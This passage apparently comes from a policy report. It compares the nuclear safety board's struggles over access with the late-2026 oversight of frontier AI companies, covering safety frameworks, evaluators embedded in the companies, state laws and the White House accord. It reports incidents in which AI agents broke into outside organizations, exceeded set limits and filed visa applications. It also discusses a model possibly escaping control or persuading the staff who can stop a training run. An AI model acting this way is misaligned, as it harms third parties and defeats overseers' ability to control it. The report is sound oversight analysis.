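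By contrast, one recommendation had some effect even though DOE rejected it. Savannah River refills weapons with tritium, which is radioactive and decays by about 5.5 percent a year. If tritium burns, it forms radioactive water vapor, which people absorb through their lungs and skin. In 2019 the Board concluded that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give large doses to people working in nearby buildings. In Recommendation 2019-2, it asked for better safeguards. DOE argued in essence that its existing measures and planned improvements were sufficient.

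The Board kept pressing the issue, and in October 2023 it required DOE to report every year on its progress in upgrading the safety systems there. A DOE presentation in April 2026 still listed 2019-2 among its safety priorities, but the annual report due on April 4, 2026, had not arrived by July. So DOE kept working on the problem behind a recommendation it had rejected, while it stalled on one it had accepted. The Secretary's formal answer seems to matter less than whether DOE's managers are willing to act, and the Board can influence that only by continuing to raise the subject publicly.

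### The first dispute over access, 2018–2022

In 2018 DOE issued Order 140.1, which set out how its staff should deal with the Board. According to Lee (2026), in an April 29 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, the order claimed that DOE rather than the Board would decide what access was appropriate, and that DOE could withhold drafts and other "deliberative" material, meaning records of how officials reach a decision.

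Congress rejected both claims within about two years. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusing access. It also barred the Board from publishing deliberative information that DOE gives it, which implies that the Board is entitled to see such information. In October 2020 GAO found that the order had wrongly given DOE the final say over the Board's access, and that the law had not excluded drafts even before Congress amended it. DOE replaced the order with a version that accepted this.

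Congress also told the two agencies to write down how they would work together. They signed a memorandum of understanding on February 17, 2022, and a supplementary agreement that June. The two documents covered access to facilities, people and information, including DOE's databases, and gave the Board a part in reviewing draft safety rules. GAO counted the agreement as a success when it reviewed the Board in 2025. Congress had sided with the Board, but the Board could enforce the result only by going back to Congress.

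### From five members to one

The Board had serious problems of its own during the same years. In 2018 two outside assessments, by the National Academy of Public Administration and by the inspector general who audits the Board, found its members so divided that the staff had lost confidence in them. Outsiders had begun to question whether the Board could do its job. The staff's engagement and satisfaction score was about 39 out of 100 in 2017.

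By 2025 the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from the two assessors and GAO, and the staff's score had risen to 70. But at the end of 2024, almost 60 percent of the Board's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review, partly because it put inspections first.

One remedy later caused more damage than the quarrels had. Congress wanted uncooperative members to leave, so in the fiscal 2020 act it barred members from staying after their terms expired except to preserve a quorum. That rule works if the president and the Senate replace members on time, but the Board has not had all five members since 2017. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost its quorum again in January 2025, when its chair left. When the term of its acting chair, Thomas Summers, ended that October, he had to leave because there was no quorum to preserve. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's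 Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left Patricia Lee, a former executive at the Savannah River National Laboratory, as the only member.

Without a quorum, the Board cannot issue recommendations or hold hearings. According to GAO, after a year without one, which ended in January 2026, the Board can essentially offer DOE only non-binding advice. The Secretary could always reject the Board's recommendations, but had to answer them in writing and, after accepting one, to plan and act on it. A letter from one member has much less legal force.

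The staff kept working, and the inspectors stayed at their sites. The Board formally told Wright that it would remain active (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter*). Shortly before he left, Summers had said that the Board would lose some of its powers and keep others (Exchange Monitor, *DNFSB authority reduced with only one member*). DOE officials had told GAO that the number of members did not affect their daily dealings with the Board.

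By spring 2026, however, some DOE officials had told the Board's staff that certain requests had gone unanswered because the Board lacked a quorum. Lee replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum, and that existing delegations covered some of the chair's powers and let the staff carry out certain Board functions. Her argument looks strong on access, since the law puts that duty on the Secretary without requiring a quorum. It may be weaker for the new reports she has demanded since January 2026, because GAO's reading suggests that DOE could treat those demands as advice.

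### The memorandum of March 10, 2026

On March 10, 2026, two senior DOE officials sent the managers of DOE's field offices a memorandum on dealing with the Board. They were James McConnell of NNSA, which runs the weapons program, and Greg Sosson of the office that cleans up old sites. They told staff not to provide anything they believed might be outside the Board's authority or were unsure about. Staff should instead tell the Board that they needed to review the request, then send it to headquarters and the department's lawyers. Where existing DOE orders conflicted with the memorandum, staff were to follow the memorandum.

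McConnell and Sosson explained that field offices had complained that the Board's staff sometimes asked for more than the law allowed. The Board was an advisory agency, they said, and its inspectors had no authority to direct changes in operations. They added that not every building at a weapons site was a defense nuclear facility, and that the law excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the Board's functions. Because the Board could review only standards "currently applicable", they said, DOE should not give it drafts or records of internal deliberation, which the president and the Secretary were entitled to protect.

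Some of this is right. Nobody disputes that the Board only advises, and a weapons site contains offices, workshops and laboratories outside the Board's remit. Officials may also write less candidly in a draft if they expect a critic to read it.

The other claims are harder to defend. The memorandum cites the clause that excludes weapon safety from the Board's functions but omits the next sentence, which gives the Board access to any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work. Its position on drafts is the one Congress overrode after 2018. DOE could argue that Congress cannot override the president's constitutional privilege to keep advice confidential, but that privilege would be a strange reason to withhold a weekly summary of events at a uranium plant.

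The Board's acting general counsel wrote to lawyers at DOE and NNSA on March 18 and asked for a meeting. They had not replied by April 29, when Lee raised the Board's objections with Wright and asked him to answer within 30 days. Wright had not answered by July 10, when Lee (2026) reported to Congress that the Board's difficulties with access were the most significant in its history.

### The eight denials

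In her January report, Lee had told Congress that DOE was slow to reply but had not formally denied the Board any information. In the next six months, DOE explicitly denied eight requests. The table lists each request and DOE's answer, as Lee reported them.

| What the Board asked for | DOE's answer |
|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular call with its sites about safety and operations | The call is only for NNSA's staff and contractors. It sent the slides. |
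| Reports every two weeks from safety and operations managers at the Nevada nuclear site, and notices of start-ups | It stopped sending them in January, then sent copies with information about other kinds of facility blacked out. |
| The Nevada site's schedule for its safety analyses | It sent a copy with the same kind of information blacked out. |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge | They contain deliberative or pre-decisional information. |
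| To observe planning meetings on repairs and upgrades at NNSA's sites | The meetings are pre-decisional and largely concern non-nuclear or non-defense facilities. |
| The expert reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex | The reviews are for internal purposes only. |
| To observe meetings that plan plutonium experiments in Nevada | An internal review decided not to invite the Board. |
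| The schedule of those experiments | It contains information beyond the Board's mission. |

The Board's staff had received or observed most of these for years, and had attended the planning meetings for a decade. The policy began before the March memorandum, since NNSA had already cut the staff off from the call and the Nevada reports in January, but DOE staff cited the memorandum for several later refusals.

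As far as outsiders can tell, DOE did not use any of the eight denials to hide an accident, and it still sends the Board a great deal of information. By the department's count, it provided over 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests in fiscal 2025, before most of these refusals. The Board mostly lost early warning. Inspectors use schedules to see which dangerous operations to watch next month, and a routine call may bring up a problem that nobody thought to put in a report. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a right to information but did not always know what to ask for, and routine access had spared the Board that difficulty.

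The redactions have a similar weakness because officials at the site decide which lines concern a defense nuclear facility, and the Board cannot check their judgment without seeing what they removed. A fire in a building outside the Board's remit might still threaten a building the Board oversees.

Lee listed nine more requests that DOE had neither granted nor refused by July, some of them overtaken by events. Two concerned plans to make more plutonium pits. One was for a draft plan to speed up production, which was due to consider reducing safety requirements and reexamining the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. The other was for a special study of pit production that DOE had finished but not handed over. The annual report on preventing such chain reactions, due on January 31, had not arrived either. The Board had required it since 2022 because DOE struggles to keep enough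 experts in the field.

### The review of electrical testers at Pantex

Workers at Pantex connect electrical testers to nuclear weapons while assembling, dismantling or refurbishing them. A faulty tester could send electricity into a weapon, and Sandia's engineers designed their switches and barriers partly to keep stray electricity from reaching the detonators. The testers also check that some of the weapon's safety parts work, so a wrong reading could leave a broken part in place.

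The Board's staff began reviewing the testers' safety and asked for 33 documents from NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia. NNSA supported two meetings, at Pantex in late January and with Sandia on February 10. On March 11, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its help while it considered whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction. NNSA had not answered by July 10, and Lee told Congress that the Board could not carry out the review.

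DOE had some basis for questioning the Board's jurisdiction. The Board oversees work on weapons at the plant but not the safety of the weapons' design, and a device that plugs into a weapon is close to that boundary. But Pantex relies on the testers in the safety analysis that justifies its operations, and the Board exists to examine such analyses. Taking four months over the question had the same effect as refusing, and it let NNSA avoid a formal denial that the Secretary would have had to defend.

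After workers at Pantex complained about how the plant checked the quality of certain weapon safety components, the Board carried out a formal investigation. In October 2025 it sent DOE 19 suggestions. DOE's response was due on April 15, 2026, and had not arrived by July.

### Project Velocity and the draft safety rules

DOE was rewriting its safety rules at the same time. A memo of October 17, 2025, launched Project Velocity, a review of roughly 80 DOE orders to speed up work on nuclear weapons. Wilden (2026), in *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*, quotes NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, as saying the agency was "focused on weapons production" and no longer defined only by scientific work on the stockpile.

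Weapons laboratory directors Thom Mason of Los Alamos and Kimberly Budil of Livermore made a serious case for the project. They argued that DOE had written many of its rules after particular incidents, and that these rules were hard to remove even when they had become a burden. An official who removes a rule may be blamed for the next accident but gets no credit for the time saved. The AEC had faced the opposite pressure, because nobody there got credit for preventing an accident. The directors wanted to match oversight to risk and to rely more on commercial standards where the hazards were low.

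Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons near Livermore, answers in *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* that the incidents behind the rules were often serious accidents, and that the rules had made the sites safer. Each side can be right about different rules, so somebody has to review them one at a time. The Board employs the people best suited to do that, engineers who know the plants but do not have to meet their production targets.

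Under the 2022 agreements, the Board took part in DOE's review-and-comment process, through which DOE's own safety experts also commented on drafts. DOE stopped using the process in 2026. The Board raised the problem with Wright in its *Annual Directives Letter* (2026), dated March 17. According to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under "Project Velocity" to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026), the Board could not list the standards it planned to review that year because DOE had changed how it managed and communicated revisions. The Board asked for a briefing and copies of the drafts by April 16 and received neither.

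The Board had requested, among other documents, any draft of the revised radiation rule and a memorandum in which, judging by its title, the Secretary approved removing the ALARA principle from all DOE rules. ALARA stands for "as low as reasonably achievable". It means that employers should keep workers' radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. Some critics consider ALARA too expensive for its benefits, since the harm from very small doses is uncertain, but removing it would affect everyone who handles plutonium.

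The Board had also asked in December 2025 for a list of regulations that DOE might allow to expire. It was still waiting when DOE published a rule in May 2026 that put expiry dates on several of its regulations. Tri-Valley CAREs objected that whistleblower protections and rules on nuclear accidents could lapse simply because DOE missed a renewal deadline.

In August DOE renamed Project Velocity the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative and released its first results. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that DOE had revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of which applied to that laboratory, with advice from laboratory leaders and subject experts. Both it and Exchange Monitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026) report DOE's position that it had not compromised safety or security. It is unclear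 how many of the 58 directives matter for nuclear safety at the weapons plants. The Board probably had little chance to comment on those that do, because DOE released the results five weeks after Lee told Congress that the Board had not seen large numbers of draft directives and regulations.

DOE had done something similar with its rules for pilot commercial reactors. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that the new versions were about a third as long as the old ones. DOE also moved to limit independent reviews of some large construction projects. GAO warned in July that this could let problems go unnoticed for longer.

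### How much the Board achieved

Nobody can say how many accidents the Board has prevented. It did not prevent one in February 2014, when a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at an underground disposal site in New Mexico that the Board oversees. About twenty workers took in small amounts of radioactive material, and the site stayed closed for almost three years. But DOE strengthened the safeguards at Pantex after the Board recommended it, and kept reporting on safety at Savannah River for years after rejecting a Board recommendation.

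The underground laboratory at the Nevada site shows both the power and the limits of publicity. Scientists there combine plutonium with high explosive in experiments designed to stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2024, as the laboratory was planning to expand, the Board's staff found that nobody had determined whether the geological faults running through its tunnels were active, although people had known about the faults since at least 1989. The staff feared that an earthquake could topple equipment onto an experiment and set off its explosive. In December 2024, DOE replied that NNSA was preparing to investigate.

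At a meeting of the Seismological Society of America in April 2026, the Board's scientists reported that rock on either side of some faults had shifted by more than the tunnel's height of about 17 feet. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) quotes their concerns and the Board's view that DOE had still taken no substantive action. Before the Board existed, a question like this might have stayed in a classified file for decades. Outside geologists could now debate it, although NNSA could continue its work without answering it.

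The Board did even worse on fire safety in the same laboratory. NNSA's leaders were considering an exemption from rules on sprinklers and on protecting people underground, although NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justified. The Board's staff tried for five months to get a meeting about the exemption, and NNSA conditionally approved it in the meantime. Access to drafts and planning meetings matters so much to the Board because it can only influence decisions that are still open.

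People who run the plants complain that outside reviews take time and money. The complaint is plausible, since answering 181 requests for information takes a lot of work and the Board bears none of the cost of the upgrades it recommends. But nobody seems to have measured how much its advice costs, or how much its early warnings save by catching design faults before construction. Not all of its advice adds to the burden. The order that DOE has stalled since 2024 was supposed to make the rules clearer and the process more efficient. If the Board's advice is too expensive, the Secretary can reject it and explain why. Withholding information from the Board also deprives DOE of advice it would have found useful.

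Even at its weakest, the Board has still gotten some results. In June 2025 it questioned the safeguards meant to keep radioactive liquid waste at Hanford from exploding after an earthquake. A waste explosion destroyed the tank at Mayak. DOE briefed the Board that September and delivered the written report, months late, by the following spring.

The Board's dependence on appointments is a more basic weakness than its lack of power to close a plant. An administration that finds the Board inconvenient can leave its seats empty, without having to argue with it or get Congress to abolish it. Vacancies don't prove that anyone has done this on purpose, since the Board has had them under presidents of both parties. In October 2025, Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 39* reported Summers' understanding that the White House was vetting two candidates. At a briefing on November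 12, 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) criticized the White House for still not having nominated enough members.

Two new members would restore the quorum only if they joined soon. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and the Senate took more than a year to confirm each of the Board's last two members. If two nominees took that long from the start of 2027, they would join after she had left, and the Board would need a third new member for a quorum. Each new member would also lose part of a five-year term, because the term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. Lee lost nearly two years of hers that way.

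As of November 23, 2026, the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site, according to Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. Congress had received Lee's report on the denials more than four months earlier. In a similar dispute in 2018, legislators took about two years to respond, and the Board then had enough members to hold a hearing and make its case in public.

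## Secured AI projects at the end of 2026 and the checks on them

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has only one member left, but its inspectors still work inside the weapons plants and have a legal right to be there. No federal agency has a comparable right to inspect the companies that build the most advanced AI models. To learn whether one of these companies is handling a dangerous model safely, outsiders depend on the company's own reports, evaluators it chooses to admit, a few state laws, and a voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026.

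### Secured projects and secret ones

A company secures a model mainly by protecting its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organizations in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos was a secured project but not a secret one, because Anthropic had announced it. A secured AI project becomes secret when the developer also hides what the model can do, what the safety tests found, or that the model exists.

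An unreleased AI model can still do damage. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a thief could steal its weights, its developers could misuse it, or, if it is capable enough, it could escape their control before they finish training it.

Government agencies also use AI on classified networks. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built versions of Claude for American national security agencies, which were already using them. A company trains these models, and the agency keeps secret what it asks them and how it uses the answers. If a model made a serious mistake in classified work, the agency could classify the mistake too.

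No classified project to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is publicly known. This is only moderate evidence that none exists. Training such a model takes an enormous data center and a great many specialized chips, which are hard to hide, but General Groves hid whole towns from most of the public. The federal "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump created in October 2026, is a task force of officials, despite its name. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not operate as a research laboratory.

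### Proposals for a government AGI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could do this less dangerously, without taking a position on whether it should. She bases her answer partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

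Security would be the first difficulty. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. The highest level is meant to stop the best foreign intelligence services, which can have more than 1,000 people working on hacking, recruiting insiders and tampering with equipment. At that level, the weights would be kept in a guarded building on computers with no outside connection. Background checks would be slow, and the project might not be able to clear many of the people it wanted, since by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. Engineers could also choose to work for a private company rather than live in isolation.

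Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said that the strictest rules need apply only to small groups, because most work in an AI laboratory does not require reading the full weights. If he is right, a project could guard its weights very closely and still tell outsiders what its model can do and how it behaved in tests. The usual argument for secrecy, that a rival might steal the model, supports much less secrecy than people often assume.

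Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities for a government project but lists three. The first is to keep assessing how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend (alignment). The second is to remain able to give up the race if the evidence shows that the project cannot proceed safely. The third is to plan from the start for what the country would do with AGI.

Most of her seven safety features depend on a board of technical experts, which Congress would give the legal power to approve or reject major decisions. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step is safe, at four points: before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use, and before the model got access to new systems. A supermajority of the board would have to agree each time.

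Under her pause rules, any technician who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated official, without waiting for the board. The project would bar that official from talking to the model, so that the model could not persuade the official to let the run continue. The technician might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. She compares this to the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to stop the line. A saboteur could misuse this power, so she also offers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and the project's auditors must answer quickly. The president could also order a halt.

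She wants technical staff to report to the project's leaders on a regular schedule, whenever the computing behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies she suggests a channel modeled on CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff with a technical disagreement could take it to a panel outside their chain of command and stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case.

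The project would also have its own auditors, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, a figure similar to Max Tegmark's "Compton constant". Another group would track rivals' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises. Researchers would look for ways to verify international agreements on AI. The board would limit how much of the research the project could hand over to AI systems.

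Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. She argues that a single project has an advantage here because it could set one rule for pausing without worrying about less careful domestic rivals. But a foreign rival would remain, and the commission wanted the program to race. The board could stop the project only as long as the president and Congress were willing to lose time, and they could weaken the board by leaving its seats empty, as has happened at the nuclear safety board.

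### The case against racing in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected a company to build the first AGI, keep it internal for a while and use it to speed up its own research. In his view, a small number of insiders would then have to solve the alignment problem while most of the world's experts did not know how urgent it had become. Secrecy would also leave a few people in control of a very powerful technology, with courts, legislators and the press unable to check them.

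He did not think secrecy would give much protection from China. Rivals would be racing anyway, and their spies would probably find out, as Stalin's did during the war, so secrecy would mostly keep the public uninformed.

The objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that knowing what a company has achieved can help its competitors, even without the details. A competitor that learns that a method works can stop spending money on the alternatives, which is why American scientists withheld their graphite measurement in 1940. His argument is strongest for information about results and safety, such as what a model can do, how it has misbehaved and why its developers think it is under control. It is weaker for training methods, but outsiders need those less to judge whether a company should go ahead.

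Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman object to the race itself in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from the assumption that makes a race attractive, that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its builder a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the project before it finished. The builders would be in a hurry and so more likely to lose control of the system. If they kept control, they would have more power than a democracy could easily restrain.

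They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would most like both to hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race. Suppose, for illustration, that a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected score is 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. Secrecy makes a race more likely because neither country can see what the other is doing, so each has less reason to believe that p is high.

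The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing yields 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A leader who is confident of controlling a superintelligence will see the payoffs that way. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, seems close to this view. In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), he says that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make the other risks easier to deal with. Katzke and Futerman would answer that his second claim assumes the winner can control what it has built, which is in doubt.

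### Safety frameworks and system cards

AI companies publish two main kinds of safety document. In a safety framework, a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes how the company tested it and what the tests found. Employees do most of this work, and in-house reviewers usually have better access and work faster than outside ones.

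When Hastings-Woodhouse compared the frameworks in 2025, OpenAI had committed to testing a model each time its effective compute doubled. Effective compute counts both the computing used in training and improvements in how efficiently the company uses it. Anthropic tested at each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at each sixfold increase, so effective compute could double about two and a half times between Google DeepMind's tests. She found the danger thresholds poorly defined, and none of the frameworks specified test results that would trigger a specific response.

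The companies also write these documents and can change them. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable, since a company that paused alone might just hand the lead to a competitor, but it also shows how unreliable such a promise is when keeping it would hurt the company.

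Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model. A model that stays inside the company has no release to prompt one, though the company may rely on it every day.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, said the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

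Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. The METR employees cannot see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models, because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic says it will usually try to share design details when the stakes justify it. That exception could matter because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

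METR can publish its conclusions on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can redact only a few categories of information agreed in advance, and if METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. These terms are better than those of JASON, whose sponsors can withhold its reports.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behavior. METR can warn, but the announced terms don't let it stop a training run or a release, and no law would prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement. The main protection is that Anthropic would have to explain itself if METR left or complained.

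OpenAI took longer, signing agreements on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase of assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but says the agreements do not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a first step, which is still possible.

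A dispute at OpenAI in October raised the question of whether employees can talk freely to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. But evaluators learn a great deal from employees who tell them where to look, so they would find less if employees believed that talking was dangerous, even if that belief were mistaken.

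In the same report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. This rule is sensible, but it leaves open who else will pay. There are also few evaluation groups. METR is working inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI and investigated OpenAI's most serious incident of the year. If its staff share a blind spot, several of the checks on these two companies will miss the same problem.

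### How the public learned of the 2026 incidents

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in that had ended three days earlier. OpenAI did not find until July 20, after the public disclosure, that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had probably caused it during a test. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

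The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was probably the best independent investigation of an AI accident so far, and the public could read it within weeks. But it depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because no law required the company to open its internal records to METR, and METR could not order it to change anything.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during faulty tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). People outside the company therefore learned of the earliest incident three or four months after it happened.

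OpenAI was much faster in September. On September 20 it stopped a training run after an agent went beyond the limits set for it. By September 25 it had disclosed the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed government websites, which the public learned about only weeks or months later. The pause shows that a company can stop its own work quickly when it chooses to, but OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger was serious enough to pause.

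In October, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. This was the first case for the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", which suggests they thought they had heard about the incident too late.

The public record probably leans toward incidents that affected somebody outside the developer, because victims like Hugging Face have their own reasons to report them. If a model misbehaved only inside its developer's systems, outsiders would depend on the developer to tell them, unless an evaluator or an employee did.

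### State laws and government testing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, the category that system cards are most likely to miss. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require an outside audit or give state inspectors the right to enter a company. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

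The future of these laws is uncertain. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A newer Super Intelligence task force, announced on November 5, will take over its work, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department's memo focuses on criminals and foreign states that misuse AI and on companies that break the law. It does not address how well companies control their own models during testing.

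Government scientists also test models before release, but by agreement with the companies. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to EY. An executive order in June formalized these reviews. A leaked draft had proposed 90 days for them, but the signed order allowed 30 after the industry objected, according to PPC Land. Thirty days may be enough to test for known dangers but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. The U.S. government was entitled to more information under an order President Biden signed in 2023, which required companies to notify it before training very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked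 that order in January 2025.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, signed the White House accord. They promised to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to keep those systems from hacking into or using other systems "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

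Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Clayton chairs it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Department of War, and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no legal authority. Its charter, adopted on October 15, runs for 120 days, until mid-February 2027.

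At its first meeting, the task force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. David Sacks, an investor who had objected to the 90-day review in the draft order, will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can handle AI harms. These laws work best after someone has been harmed and can prove who caused it.

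Trump told the task force to keep the United States ahead in AI while also dealing with its dangers, and these two jobs could conflict. Clayton defends the combination in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* by comparing AI to aviation, where he says the government promoted both flying and safety. But after a 1996 crash in Florida, Congress took the job of promoting air travel away from the aviation safety agency because of concern that it conflicted with safety. Congress had already separated the AEC's promotion and safety roles in 1974.

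Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, views the voluntary approach more favorably. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that the companies will need to work with the government and others to ensure safety and public trust.

The accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when administration officials met the signatories. By December 31, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will monitor their models for unexpected access to other systems. By January 31, 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it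 easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and none of the deadlines requires an auditor to publish anything.

Michael's committee could make a bigger practical difference. It is developing procedures for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems, which might prevent another wait like the one for news of Anthropic's April tests. The White House's account of the plan mentions only warnings to the government, so officials might learn of an accident long before the people it affected.

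## What the cases have in common, and how far they apply to AI

In the nuclear programs, too, officials often knew of an accident or a danger long before the people it affected. The table compares the cases on who reviewed safety, what the reviewers could see, whether they could stop the work, and how long the public waited to be told. The wait runs from the event to the first public account, with a second figure where fuller information came out later.

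| Case | Who reviewed safety | What they could see | Could they stop the work? | How long the public waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–1946 | The theorists working on the bomb | All the available physics, but no measurements of nitrogen fusion | They found no reason to try | Under 4 years for the question, 33 for the calculation |
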